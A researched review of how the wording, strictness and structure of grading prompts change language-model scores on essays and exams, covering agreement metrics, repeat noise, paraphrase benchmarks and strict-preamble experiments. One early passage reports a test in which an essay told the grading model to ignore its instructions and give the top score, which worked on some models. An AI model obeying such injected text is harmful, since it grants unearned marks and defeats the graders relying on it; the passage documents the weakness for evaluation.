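# How the wording and complexity of prompts change the scores language models give to essays

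## How a language model grades an essay, and how its scores are checked

Automated essay scoring uses software to score students' essays, usually with the aim of matching the scores a trained human rater would give. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring*, a synthesis of 65 studies, trace the field back to Project Essay Grade, a 1966 system that predicted raters' scores from word counts, sentence length and punctuation. For later systems, specialists similarly chose measurable features of writing, and a statistical model learned from human-scored essays how to weigh them. A large language model, a program trained on enormous quantities of text that can follow instructions in ordinary language, can score essays without this preparation. A teacher or testing company writes instructions, attaches the essay and gets a score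 in the reply.

In *Validity Arguments for Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications*, Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2024) point out that the older systems are built to predict human ratings, whereas a language model working from instructions alone has no explicit connection to those ratings. Its scores depend on the model, the essay and the wording of the instructions, so changing the wording can change a student's score.

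The grading prompt is the set of instructions given to the grading model. The essay question is the task the student wrote about. Much of the literature also calls the essay question the "prompt", which makes many papers confusing. A model grader is a language model together with its grading prompt and settings, and changing any of these makes a different grader.

### One grading call

A grading prompt often begins by giving the model a role. The prompts in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) begin "You are an expert essay grader". The task comes next, or first if there is no role. Casabianca and colleagues, who work at the testing organisation ETS, used GPT-4, a 2023 model, to score answers to writing tasks from three standardised tests (the GRE, Praxis and TOEFL). They instructed the model to evaluate a student's answer with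 the rubric, meaning the written criteria and score levels. The prompt then supplied the essay question, the rubric and the answer, each between its own pair of tags.

Those boundaries matter because the model receives the instructions and the essay as one continuous text. Casabianca and colleagues tested an answer that told the model to ignore its instructions and award the top score. This worked on some models but not others.

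The last part of the prompt specifies the format of the reply. The ETS prompt required JSON, a format that programs can read, with one score and three short reasons. The prompt also included an instruction to give a 0 to any answer that would frustrate a high school English teacher, which added a criterion to the official rubric. A program extracts the score from the model's reply, and the next essay is sent in a new call. Researchers use the same procedure, called "LLM-as-a-judge", to grade text that AI systems write.

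Of the settings, temperature matters most here. A language model writes its reply piece by piece. It computes a probability for every possible next piece, and temperature controls how it picks one. Suppose that, where the score belongs, a model gives "4" a probability of 60% and "3" a probability of 40%. At temperature 0 it picks the most likely option, so the essay gets a 4 every time. At temperature 1 it samples in proportion to the probabilities, so the essay gets a 3 in about two runs out of five.

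Researchers therefore tend to set temperature to 0, which reduces repeat noise (variation in a model's scores when the same prompt is run again) but does not always remove it. Casabianca and colleagues found that GPT-4's scores still varied at 0, while those of a fine-tuned Llama model did not. Newer models come close to full consistency. In *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026) rescored 165 psychology assignments five times at temperature 0 with each of three current models. The degree class stayed the same for 87% to 99% of the assignments, depending on the model. The assignments included research reports and case studies as well as exam answers and coursework essays.

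Rubrics come in two types. A holistic rubric yields one overall score, while an analytic rubric yields a score for each trait, such as organisation, vocabulary or grammar. Gaudeau (2025) explains in *Beyond the Gold Standard in Analytic Automated Essay Scoring* that research long favoured holistic rubrics because the field developed around marking language tests. But a single score gives a learner little guidance on what to improve.

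Grading prompts also vary widely in how much they contain. The shortest prompt of Kucia and colleagues contains little more than a request for a holistic score. At the other end, *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI (2026)* describes an analytic set-up in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 grades five traits plus overall quality, with a description and worked examples for each.

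| Part of the grading prompt | Minimal: Kucia and colleagues | Elaborate: *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* |
|---|---|---|
| Role and setting | An expert essay grader | A grader for a university study, with a note that college students had 35 minutes to learn about a topic and write |
| Scale | 1 to 6, in equal whole steps | 0 to 10 |
| Criteria | None | A description of the trait |
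| Worked examples | None | Two essays, each with a suggested score and the reasons for it |
| Standards | None | Follow the examples and stay consistent across essays |

The human graders in that study trained on the same two examples the model was given, so both had the same reference points. Elaborate prompting means adding anything to a plain request for a score: a full rubric, worked examples, reasoning steps, repeated scoring or several graders.

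### Three kinds of change to a grading prompt

Prompt sensitivity is how much the scores for the same essays change when the grading prompt changes. The term covers three kinds of experiment, and the same result would mean something different in each.

A paraphrase rewords the grading prompt without changing the judgement required or the scale. For example, "Rate this essay from 1 to 6" might become "Give this essay a score between 1 and 6". A human rater would treat the two alike, so apart from the variation seen when the same prompt is repeated, any difference in scores is error. Researchers can detect this error without human scores and express its effect as a generalizability coefficient, the share of score variance that would remain after switching to another equally acceptable prompt, model or run.

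Changing an instruction means asking the grader for a different judgement or giving it new information about the standard. Examples include adding "Grade strictly", replacing a scale of 1 to 6 with one of 0 to 100, and replacing bare trait names with a full rubric. Human raters would respond to such changes too, and should. A change in the scores is therefore not a defect in itself, and the experimenter has to check whether they moved towards the human scores or away from them.

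A change of strategy keeps the criteria and the scale the same but changes the scoring procedure. Corsi and colleagues, for instance, compared asking the model for a mark outright with asking it to work through the criteria one at a time, and with asking it to choose a degree class before choosing a mark within that class. Other strategies include repeated scoring, panels of graders, and chain-of-thought, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it gives the score. The order of items in the reply can also matter. The ETS format put the score before the reasons, so the written reasons could not influence the score. Since most strategies need extra computing, the practical question is whether they improve accuracy.

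Replacing a two-line prompt with a two-page one lengthens the text, adds criteria and perhaps asks for reasoning, all at once. If agreement then falls, it is impossible to tell which change caused it. Corsi and colleagues guarded against this by keeping the task instruction, the output format and the order of the prompt's blocks the same in every version. But they wrote only one text for each condition, and they limit their conclusions to those texts. Without paraphrases of each condition, readers cannot tell whether an effect comes from the instruction or from its particular wording.

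### Measuring agreement with human scores

The simplest measures start by subtracting the human score from the model's score for each essay. The average of these differences is the severity bias. A negative value means the model is harsher than the human raters. A model can have a severity bias of zero and still be wrong about every essay, because errors in opposite directions cancel.

Mean absolute error avoids this by averaging the sizes of the misses and ignoring their signs. Root mean square error (RMSE) squares each miss, averages the squares and takes the square root, so large misses count for more. A grader that misses four essays by one point each has a mean absolute error of 1 and an RMSE of 1. If it gets three right and misses the fourth by four points, the mean absolute error is still 1, but the RMSE is 2.

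None of these numbers shows whether there is score compression, in which model scores have a narrower spread than human scores. In the data of Corsi and colleagues, the standard deviation of the models' marks was between 0.46 and 0.83 times that of the human marks, depending on the model and the university. The models marked the weakest assignments too high and the strongest too low. A model with this pattern can look acceptable on average even though it misgrades the weakest and strongest students.

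The usual summary statistic is quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), which measures agreement between two sets of ordered scores, corrected for chance. It weights each disagreement by the square of its distance on the scale. On a six-point scale, a two-point difference counts four times as much as a one-point difference, and a 1 in place of a 6 counts twenty-five times as much. QWK is 1 minus the ratio of the total weighted disagreement to the amount expected if the same scores were paired at random. It equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

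That definition does not make it obvious why a QWK is low. Another form does, and Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, found that it missed the exact value by only 0.005 on average in simulated essay scores:

QWK ≈ 2rST / (S² + T² + d²)

Here r is the correlation between model and human scores, which reflects how closely the two rise and fall together. S is the spread (standard deviation) of the model scores, T the spread of the human scores, and d the severity bias. When S equals T and d is zero, QWK equals r. Any mismatch in spread or average pulls it below a positive r. Take a grader with a correlation of 0.8 and set the human spread to 1:

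| Model grader | r | S | T | d | QWK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same average and spread as the humans | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Half a standard deviation too harsh | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.71 |
| A full standard deviation too harsh | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.53 |
| Compressed to half the human spread | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.64 |

The ranking of the essays is the same in the first three rows. QWK falls from 0.80 to 0.53 only because every essay's score drops by the same amount. Raising every score by that amount would lower QWK equally, since d is squared. So when a new grading prompt lowers QWK, the model may have become worse at telling good essays from bad ones, or it may only have become harsher.

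With a prompt that only named the traits and the scale, Kucia and colleagues had the open model Llama 3.1 70B score essays by English learners from 1 to 5. QWK was 0.57 for cohesion and 0.20 for grammar, and the gap came mostly from the model's harsher scoring of grammar. Its grammar scores averaged 1.04 points below the human ones, against 0.12 points for cohesion. Solving the formula for r gives correlations of roughly 0.58 for cohesion and 0.50 for grammar. If the harshness on grammar vanished and nothing else changed, the QWK for grammar would be about 0.49.

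A constant error of this kind is easy to correct. Corsi and colleagues estimated a correction on a calibration set, the human-marked work they had also used to choose prompts, and tested it on a held-out set they had used for neither purpose. Adding 3.9 marks to every score from Claude Opus 4.6 raised its QWK from 0.39 to 0.46 and cut its mean absolute error from 7.4 marks to 6.7. Compression was harder to correct. When they also stretched the scores to match the human spread, QWK rose to 0.49, but the mean absolute error rose to 7.6, worse than with no correction, because stretching magnified the individual errors.

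By custom, an automated scorer needs a QWK of at least 0.70 against human scores before a testing programme uses it alongside human raters. Doewes, Kurdhi and Saxena, in *Evaluating Quadratic Weighted Kappa as the Standard Performance Metric*, show that the range and form of the scores can affect whether a scorer reaches that threshold. If one rater gives three essays 1, 2 and 3 and another gives them 2, 1 and 3, QWK is 0.50. If both raters instead give the third essay a 4, QWK rises to 0.78, although they disagree by the same amount, because QWK measures disagreement relative to the spread of scores. On one set of real essays, training and testing the same scoring algorithm on the sum of two human scores instead of their average raised its QWK from 0.675 to 0.702, past the threshold. Albatarni and Elsayed (2026), in *Quadratic Weighted Kappa Is Not Enough for Evaluating Automated Essay Scoring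 Models*, show that small samples and lopsided score distributions can also make QWK unstable or misleading. Comparing QWK between two grading prompts on the same essays is much safer than comparing it between two datasets.

### Human scores as a reference point

Every measure above uses the human score as the right answer, but human raters disagree. In the ETS data, two human ratings of the same answer correlated at 0.94 on Praxis, 0.90 on the GRE and only 0.70 on TOEFL. GPT-4's TOEFL scores correlated with the second rater's at 0.79, higher than the first rater's did, although this figure is based on 123 answers. On Praxis, where the human raters nearly always agreed, GPT-4's correlation was 0.53. For degree-level marking in psychology, Corsi and colleagues cite correlations between first and second markers from 0.47 to 0.93. Their own corpus had only one agreed mark per assignment, so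 they could not measure human disagreement in it directly.

Uto calculates how this noise limits the best attainable result. If each human score is a true score (the average over all the raters who might have marked the essay) plus a random error, even a perfect grader, which outputs the true score, would not match the human scores exactly. If a share ρ of the variance in the human reference comes from true differences between essays, the highest possible correlation is √ρ. This is also very nearly the highest possible QWK for a grader whose scores have the same average and spread as the human reference.

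On ASAP, a widely used collection of student essays, two human raters agree at an average QWK of 0.75, and Uto puts the ceiling for a perfect grader at 0.93. On ELLIPSE, the collection of English learners' essays that Kucia and colleagues used, the figures are 0.50 and 0.82. The ceiling is higher than human agreement because the reference score combines two raters' scores, which cancels part of their error. A model can therefore agree with the reference score more closely than two raters agree with each other and still be far from perfect.

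Uto proposes a third figure for judging a grader meant to replace one rater, the QWK of a grader whose errors are as large as a single human's. For cohesion on ELLIPSE this figure is 0.58, and Llama nearly reaches it with 0.57. Both values are below the customary threshold of 0.70.

All this assumes that raters err independently. If they share a bias, averaging two raters' scores doesn't remove it, and Uto acknowledges that the true ceiling may then be lower. Kucia and colleagues suspect a shared bias in the grammar scores, where human raters may forgive mistakes as long as the meaning stays clear. With a severity bias of −1.04, Llama graded more harshly than these raters, but not necessarily too harshly. When two grading prompts are compared on the same essays, random error in the human scores lowers the agreement of both. A shared bias is more troublesome, because the prompt with the higher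 agreement may only be reproducing that bias better.

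## Experiments that reword the instructions without changing the task

A paraphrased prompt requires the same judgement on the same scale, so it should not change any score. Most experiments that test this use short texts, such as summaries and chatbot replies, but one used student essays.

### A history rubric in three tones

Pol and Xie (2025), in *The Effect of Rubric Language on Essay Scoring Accuracy in LLMs*, took ten essays from the Advanced Placement exam in U.S. history, which American high school students take for college credit. The College Board, which runs the exam, had released the essays with expert scores and the scoring rubric. Pol and Xie had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash score each essay from 0 to 6 with three versions of that rubric: the official text, one that put the criteria in an affirming tone, and one that put them in a deficit-oriented tone, which dwells on what an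 essay lacks.

To check that only the tone had changed, Pol and Xie used SBERT, a program that turns a text into a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and identical texts get a similarity of 1. Pol and Xie required a similarity of at least 0.95.

With the official rubric, the models matched the experts' scores exactly about 74% of the time, more often than with either rewording. With the affirming rubric, the models' average score was 0.2 points above the human average. With the deficit-oriented rubric, it was 1.2 points below, a fifth of the scale.

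With only ten essays, an average rise of 0.2 points could come from two essays moving up one point each. An average fall of 1.2 points is twelve points in all, which is much less likely to be due to chance, but ten essays are too few to show how large the fall would be on other essays. Both figures are measured from the human scores, so they include any harshness or leniency the models already had with the official rubric. The comparison between the models is weaker still. With the deficit-oriented rubric, Gemini lowered the scores of mid-range essays (human score of 3 or 4) about four times as often as GPT-4o did, but only some of the ten essays fall in that range, so the ratio could depend on a few scores.

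The deficit-oriented rubric is also a doubtful paraphrase. Changing a few phrases in a long rubric barely lowers a similarity score, even if it changes the grading standard. A rubric that awards a point for a defensible thesis is logically equivalent to one that withholds the point unless the thesis is defensible, but a reader may take the second as a cue to look for faults, much as if told to grade strictly. Some of the 1.2-point shift may therefore be a reasonable response to a changed instruction. Human raters using the same three rubrics could settle this. If their scores did not change, the models' shift would be error.

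### Repeat noise in before-and-after comparisons

In a simple before-and-after comparison, researchers score the essays once with each wording and count the scores that change. This method attributes all random variation between runs to the wording. In the earlier example, a model at temperature 1 scores an essay 4 with a probability of 60% and 3 with a probability of 40%. Two runs of the identical prompt therefore give different scores 48% of the time (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6). A paraphrase that has no effect would also appear to change the score 48% of the time.

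Setting the temperature to 0 does not always prevent variation between runs. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two OpenAI models repeatedly choose the better of two replies to each of 29 questions. GPT-4.1-mini departed from its majority verdict in 13.9% of runs at temperature 1 and in 7.9% at temperature 0. Yagubyan shuffled the order of the two replies between runs, which may account for part of this variation.

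Running the original prompt a second time gives a baseline for judging the effect of rewording, and this can overturn a conclusion. Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, used Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite at temperature 0 to evaluate reviews of machine-learning papers. One of their measures was the share of a paper's critical flaws that each review had caught. On this measure, two runs of the original prompts correlated at 0.68, and results from paraphrased prompts correlated with the original results at 0.70. The paraphrasing therefore disturbed the results no more than a rerun did, although the 0.70 alone would have suggested considerable prompt sensitivity.

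### Subtracting the noise: JudgeSense

*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, 2026) includes this baseline in every comparison. The benchmark has 880 items in four tasks, none of which involves essays. The grader rates the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5 (250 items), decides whether a statement is factually correct (250), chooses which of two passages is more relevant to a search query (250), or chooses the better of two replies to a question (130). Twenty-five models from eight developers did the grading, all but one at temperature 0. The group leans towards small and mid-sized models and includes none from OpenAI.

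Bellibatlu wrote five wordings of the grading prompt for each task. For coherence, "Rate the coherence of this text" becomes "How coherent is the following text?", with the same scale and the same labels at its ends. Each item gets two of the five wordings, and the measurement goes as follows:

1. The model scores the item once with each wording. The share of items on which the two scores are identical is the paraphrase agreement.
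2. The model scores the item a second time with each wording, with nothing changed. The share of items on which a repeat gives the same score as before is the repeat agreement.
3. Paraphrase agreement minus repeat agreement gives the effect of the wording. A negative number means that rewording changed more scores than rerunning did.

On coherence, Claude Haiku 4.5 had a paraphrase agreement of 0.792 and a repeat agreement of 0.998, so rewording the instructions changed about 21 more scores in every hundred than rerunning them did.

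A little algebra shows what the subtraction measures. Let p be the probability that the model gives a certain score with one wording, and q the probability that it gives that score with the other. Two runs with different wordings match with a probability of Σpq, summed over all possible scores. Two runs with the same wording match with a probability of Σp² or Σq², depending on the wording. The expected difference is therefore

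Σpq − ½(Σp² + Σq²) = −½ Σ(p − q)²

This can never be above zero, and it is exactly zero only if both wordings produce identical probabilities, which hardly any two prompts do. With enough data, almost any rewording will show a statistically significant loss, even if the loss is trivial. So Bellibatlu also tests whether the loss is greater than 0.02, a threshold for practical importance chosen after the first model's results were in.

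The formula also shows that noise can hide an effect. Suppose one wording gives an essay a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 3, and another wording reverses those chances. At temperature 1, the formula gives an expected difference of only −0.04. At temperature 0, the essay always gets a 4 with the first wording and a 3 with the second, so the formula gives −1, even though the wording has the same influence on the model's probabilities in both cases.

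A small loss of agreement after rewording is therefore no evidence that a noisy grader is stable. In JudgeSense, one of the two DeepSeek V4 Flash set-ups had a paraphrase agreement of 0.628 on coherence and a repeat agreement of 0.630. The difference of 0.002 suggests that wording had almost no effect, yet the model changed more than a third of its scores when the prompt stayed the same. The same caution applies to the result of Phan and colleagues, because a correlation of 0.68 between identical runs means that noise could easily mask a real effect.

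Bellibatlu deals with this by excluding results from the conclusions, though not from the tables, when a model's repeat agreement on a task is below 0.90. The rule excludes 11 of the 98 combinations of model and task, six of them on coherence. It also affects the average losses, because it filters on one of the two numbers in the subtraction. Without it, the average loss on coherence would be 0.158 instead of 0.181, and the averages for the other tasks would hardly change.

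The software around a model can also introduce such noise. Bellibatlu ran Claude Haiku 4.5 again through an agent harness, a program that lets a model work through tasks on its own. The harness sent the items in batches of fifty and gave no control over temperature. Repeat agreement on coherence fell from 0.998 to 0.684, and paraphrase agreement from 0.792 to 0.560. The measured effect of wording shrank from −0.206 to −0.124, although the scores were far less reliable. A school could be misled in the same way if it tests a grading prompt in one program and then uses it in another.

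### How much rewording changed the scores

The averages over all models that met the minimum are as follows.

| Task in JudgeSense | Possible answers | Models counted | Average effect of rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence of a summary | 1 to 5 | 19 | −0.181 |
| Factual accuracy of a statement | Yes or no | 24 | −0.057 |
| Better of two replies | A or B | 20 | −0.045 |
| More relevant of two passages | A or B | 24 | −0.034 |

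Models from one developer share much of their training, so seven models from a single company are not seven independent pieces of evidence. After Bellibatlu accounts for this, the losses on coherence and factual accuracy are still reliably greater than 0.02, but it remains uncertain whether the losses on the other two tasks are.

Coherence is the task closest to essay scoring, since the grader has to place a whole text on a scale, and it is where the models differed most. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, lost 0.332, while Gemini 3.7 Flash lost only 0.062. But Gemini's repeat agreement was 0.902, barely above the minimum, so noise may be hiding part of its sensitivity. Mistral Medium's stability is more convincing, with a loss of 0.086 and a repeat agreement of 0.978. Model size did not reliably predict stability. Within the Qwen 3 family, a model with four times as many parameters was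 not consistently steadier.

Much of the loss on coherence comes from its five-point scale, because a grader with five possible answers has more ways to change its answer than a grader with two. When Bellibatlu merged the ratings into high (4 or 5) and low (1 to 3), the loss fell from 0.181 to 0.074. That is still the largest of the four losses, but only about 1.3 times the loss on factual accuracy. Dividing the ratings at a different point would have given a different figure.

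The low figures for the two-answer tasks do not show that yes-or-no grading is safe from rewording, because they may reflect either real stability or a format too coarse to show changes in the model's confidence. If a rewording takes a model from near certainty to a slight preference for "yes", the recorded answer stays the same, whereas a similar shift on a five-point scale would often change the score.

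On coherence, the typical model gave 76% of the summaries the same rating with both wordings. Most of the other ratings differed by only one point, so the typical QWK between the two sets of ratings was still 0.82. If essay scores behaved like these ratings, a new wording would change the scores of roughly 18 more essays in every hundred than rerunning the same prompt would, usually by one point. Such changes would have little effect on a class average but could decide whether a student near the pass mark passes. Averaging each essay's scores over several wordings could reduce these changes, and *Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores* (2025) tests this on journal articles.

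JudgeSense counts changed scores but doesn't show whether one wording produces lower scores than another. Each item received only two of the five wordings, so any difference between wordings could equally come from the items they were used on. Consistent scores also aren't necessarily accurate. A model that rated every summary 4 would be perfectly consistent, and it would match the rounded average of three human raters on 35% of the summaries, compared with 45% for the best of the 25 models.

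### What went wrong in the first version

The first version of JudgeSense, which Bellibatlu published in April 2026, tested nine models on 494 pairs of wordings. All nine appeared to change their verdict on about 37% of the factual-accuracy items when the wording changed. Bellibatlu has since withdrawn that version's data and rebuilt the benchmark.

One of the five wordings caused the low agreement. Four asked in effect whether the text was accurate, but the fifth asked whether it contained errors, so a model that answered both questions correctly gave opposite answers, and the program counted this as a disagreement. Agreement was nearly the same for every model, which suggested a fault in the benchmark rather than in the models. It rose from about 0.63 to about 0.9 once the reversed wording was taken into account.

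Bellibatlu had asked GPT-4o-mini whether the two prompts in each pair were equivalent, and it approved 494 of 500 pairs, including most of those with the reversed question. Pol and Xie's SBERT screen is a similar automatic check and deserves similar caution. In the rebuilt benchmark, a program confirms that all wordings ask for the same answers in the same direction. No person or model has independently judged whether the final pairs mean the same thing, so their equivalence remains an assumption, although Bellibatlu prints every wording for readers to inspect.

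Another defect made the models look too stable. In the two tasks that compare texts, the correct answer always came first. Eight of the nine models answered "A" every time and so scored a perfect 1.000 for consistency, which showed only that they never changed their answer. The rebuilt version presents each pair in both orders.

The first version also had no baseline from repeating the same prompt. Its results did not hold in the rebuilt benchmark, even on coherence, which neither the reversed question nor the fixed order affected. In the first version, Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept the same rating on 99% of the pairs and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 39%. In the rebuilt benchmark, which used different wordings and items and a higher limit on reply length, the figures were 83% and 69%. A model's sensitivity to one small set of paraphrases is a poor guide to its sensitivity to another.

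Bellibatlu also retracted a result from a later run with three Anthropic models, which had suggested that the task matters more than the choice of model. With 25 models, the two matter about equally. Bellibatlu attributes the earlier result to the similarity of the three models, which all come from one family.

### Majority verdicts and small edits

Repeating each judgement many times is another way to reduce noise in the comparison. For the wording experiment in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan took ten questions, each with two competing replies, and had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini each compare every pair 20 times with each of two prompts. In 5 of the 20 combinations of model and question, the majority preferred one reply with the first prompt but not with the second.

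A majority of 20 answers is much steadier than a single answer, but it can still change by chance. Yagubyan estimates that it matches the majority of 50 runs about 97% of the time. At that rate, chance alone would produce about one change in 20 cases, and more if the ten questions included many close calls, which is likely because Yagubyan deliberately paired replies of similar quality. The prompts also differed in more than wording. One told the model to be an impartial judge, while the other asked for a fair and unbiased evaluator and added step-by-step instructions. The experiment therefore shows that two reasonable prompts can lead to different verdicts on close cases, but it cannot separate the effect of the wording from that of the added steps.

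Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) tested much smaller edits in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*. They made three altered copies of each grading prompt, one with typing errors in five prominent words, one with three extra line breaks, and one with synonyms for five verbs or adjectives. Seven models then rated summaries, dialogue, chatbot replies and images at temperature 0, using the original prompts and the altered copies.

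Item response theory comes from educational testing, where it estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty from the same set of answers. In this study, the rated texts are treated like students and the prompt versions like exam questions. The method uses all the scores together to estimate a single underlying quality level for each text and, for each prompt version, the level a text needs to get a 2 rather than a 1, a 3 rather than a 2, and so on.

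Choi and colleagues then group the texts by the score they received and calculate how much the estimated quality varies within each group. For each of the four versions of the prompt, they average this variation over the groups. If the edits made no difference, the four averages would be equal. They measure inconsistency as the standard deviation of the four averages divided by their mean, and accept values up to 0.10.

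No model met that standard on every criterion. On summaries, the most stable of the tasks, 11 of the 28 combinations of model and criterion met it. GPT-4o scored 0.06 for fluency and 0.29 for coherence, while GPT-4o-mini scored 0.60 for fluency and 0.06 for coherence. Typing errors that have little effect on a model's scores for one trait may affect its scores for another, so an analytic rubric would need a check on each trait.

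These figures have two weaknesses as a measure of prompt sensitivity. The study did not run the unaltered prompt a second time, so any variation between identical runs that remained at temperature 0 counts as inconsistency. The measure also cannot detect a uniform change in severity. If an edit lowered every score by one point, the same texts would still be grouped together, the four averages would be equal, and the inconsistency would be zero. The measure could therefore miss a shift like the 1.2 points that Pol and Xie observed.

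In a follow-up on dialogue, Choi and colleagues tested whether more detailed instructions make a grader less sensitive to such trivial edits. The detailed instructions helped for several models, and adding chain-of-thought sometimes helped further. With both additions, Llama 4 Maverick's inconsistency fell on all five criteria, including from 0.49 to 0.06 for naturalness. But adding chain-of-thought to the detailed instructions raised GPT-4o-mini's inconsistency on all five. These results measure consistency, and more consistent scores are not necessarily more accurate.

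Choi and colleagues regard a fully reworded prompt as a new measuring instrument that needs its own test. This is sensible advice for anyone about to change a prompt, but it doesn't remove the problem that JudgeSense measures.

### Is the sensitivity an artefact?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity of language models to prompt wording comes from how researchers check answers. They tested models on answering questions, not on grading. Researchers often check such answers with a program that looks for the right answer in a fixed format, or that ignores the written reply and compares the probabilities the model assigns to the answer options. If a new wording leads a model to write "seven" where the program expects "7", the program marks a correct answer wrong, and the model appears to be sensitive to wording.

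Hua and colleagues gave seven models the questions from six benchmarks, which included multiple-choice science questions, mathematics problems and questions about stories. They used GPT-4o to write twelve wordings of the instructions. They scored the replies mechanically where they could. They also gave Gemini 2.0 Flash the question, the correct answer and the model's reply, and used it to check whether the reply meant the same as the correct answer.

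With the mechanical method, the accuracy of Google's small Gemma 2 model on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the wording. The standard deviation across the twelve wordings was 28 percentage points, compared with half a point when Gemini checked the answers. Using Gemini also made the ranking of four open models more stable, raising the average correlation between rankings under different wordings from 0.30 to 0.92. On the mathematics problems, the correlation was 0.96 with both methods, because the mechanical check there did not rely on rigid matching and could recognise different ways of writing the same expression.

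Hua and colleagues also had people mark one model's replies to 50 sampled questions from each benchmark, under all twelve wordings. For 73% of these questions the twelve replies were either all right or all wrong, which the researchers take as evidence of stability. For the other 27%, at least one wording changed whether the answer was correct, and on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, that share was 48%. The result does support the stability of average accuracy, but an average can hold steady while individual answers change, because gains and losses cancel. A stable average is good enough for comparing models but not for grading essays, where each student receives an individual score.

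The argument has a larger gap as an account of how models grade, because Hua and colleagues reworded the instructions to the models that answered the questions but not the instructions to the checker. They therefore could not see whether rewording would have changed the checker's verdicts. Replacing Gemini with GPT-4o-mini as the checker gave nearly the same results, but this did not test the wording of the checker's instructions. The checker also had an easier job than an essay grader, since it only had to compare each reply with a known answer, and essays have no answer key. Bellibatlu distinguishes models that solve a task from models that judge someone else's work, and JudgeSense measures the second kind.

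Rigid matching can distort studies of grading as well. In the first version of JudgeSense, a fixed rule turned correct answers to the reversed question into disagreements. In the rebuilt version, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused a quarter of the requests to compare passages from medical research. Of the replies it did give, the program could not read 33% with one wording and 12% with the other. Much of the apparent disagreement therefore came from the format of the replies, and Bellibatlu does not count this result as evidence about wording. On coherence, however, the program failed to read at most 0.8% of any model's replies, far too few to explain an average loss of 0.181.

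## Experiments that change one instruction: strictness and the score scale

Paraphrasing a prompt should not change the scores, but telling the model to grade strictly should lower them. Only a comparison with human scores can show whether they fall by a sensible amount. Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, using two computer-science exams at one university. The students wrote code rather than essays, but the rubric allows partial credit, and two people marked each student's work independently.

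### A strict preamble on a programming exam

On the first exam, in computer vision, 570 students wrote programs for three questions worth 35 points in total. The grading prompt contained the question, the rubric, a model solution, grading guidelines, a breakdown of the points for each task and the student's code. It also had a short preamble that described the grader. The neutral preamble was "You are a strict but fair teaching assistant." The strict one had three sentences:

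1. "You are a HARSH teaching assistant."
2. An order to award "the MINIMUM defensible score" for any task that is incomplete, has bugs or departs from the rubric.
3. "Never give partial credit if the task does not run correctly."

Everything else in the prompt stayed the same. Habibullah and colleagues measured each model's mean absolute error against the average of the two human marks. The two humans' totals for the same student differed by 2.61 points on average. An error of 8 points or more, about three times that difference, counted as outside the usable range.

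With the neutral preamble, all 17 open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) stayed inside the range, with errors from 2.85 to 7.49 points. With the strict preamble, 14 of them fell outside it. The error of Mistral-Small-24B rose from 3.66 to 26.03 because it gave almost every student zero. Llama-3.1-8B also gave almost every student zero, and GLM-4-9B came close. Giving every student zero produces an error equal to the class average, about 26 points, so the error cannot get much worse.

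The limit of 8 points is arbitrary, and one of the three remaining models stayed only just under it, with an error of 7.92. But the strict preamble raised the error of all 17 models by at least a fifth. Larger models were not reliably more resistant. GLM-4.5-Air, with 106 billion parameters, reached an error of 21.02. The two largest models, with 235 and 480 billion parameters, stayed under the limit, but both belong to the Qwen family, so their resistance may come from the family rather than their size.

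### Withholding credit, not tone

Two other preambles, "rigorous" and "exacting", contained instructions to apply the rubric precisely but neither rule about credit. Each moved only two of 13 open-weight models out of the usable range. These preambles differ from the strict one in several ways, so Habibullah and colleagues also ran two narrower tests.

One experiment changed only the adjective. Replacing "strict" with "harsh" in the neutral preamble raised the error of each of five models by less than 0.8 points. When "FAIR" replaced "HARSH" in the strict preamble, with both rules about credit left in place, between half and nearly all of the increase in error over the neutral preamble remained, depending on the model. Mistral-Small-24B still had an error of 25.05.

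Tone did have some effect, however. GLM-4-32B's error fell from 9.66 with "HARSH" to 6.41 with "FAIR", which brought it back into the usable range. A harsh adjective had almost no effect by itself, but it seems to have made the rules about credit more damaging for some models.

In the other test, they kept the "HARSH" sentence and added each rule separately, then both together. The table gives the mean absolute error out of 35 points.

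| Model | Neutral preamble | "HARSH" sentence only | With the minimum-score rule | With the ban on partial credit | With both rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 7.49 | 9.37 | 15.55 | 12.92 | 20.26 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 3.66 | 5.62 | 10.33 | 26.04 | 26.03 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.31 | 8.46 | 23.45 | 26.04 | 26.04 |

The ban on partial credit was enough to make Mistral and Llama stop grading. The minimum-score rule did more harm to Qwen's grading. On the second exam, each model was again affected most by the same rule as on the first.

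Part of this error came from following the strict preamble, because the human graders awarded partial credit as the rubric required. But that cannot explain zeros for a whole class whose average mark was 26 out of 35. The models also could not apply the ban properly, because they did not run the code and the researchers had removed its recorded output. They had to guess from the text whether a program worked.

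### Closed models kept grading

Closed models, which are available only through their developers' services, graded more harshly but stayed within the usable range. On the first exam, error rose from 2.43 to 4.43 points for GPT-5.5, from 3.54 to 5.17 for Claude Opus 5, and from 1.86 to 2.75 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

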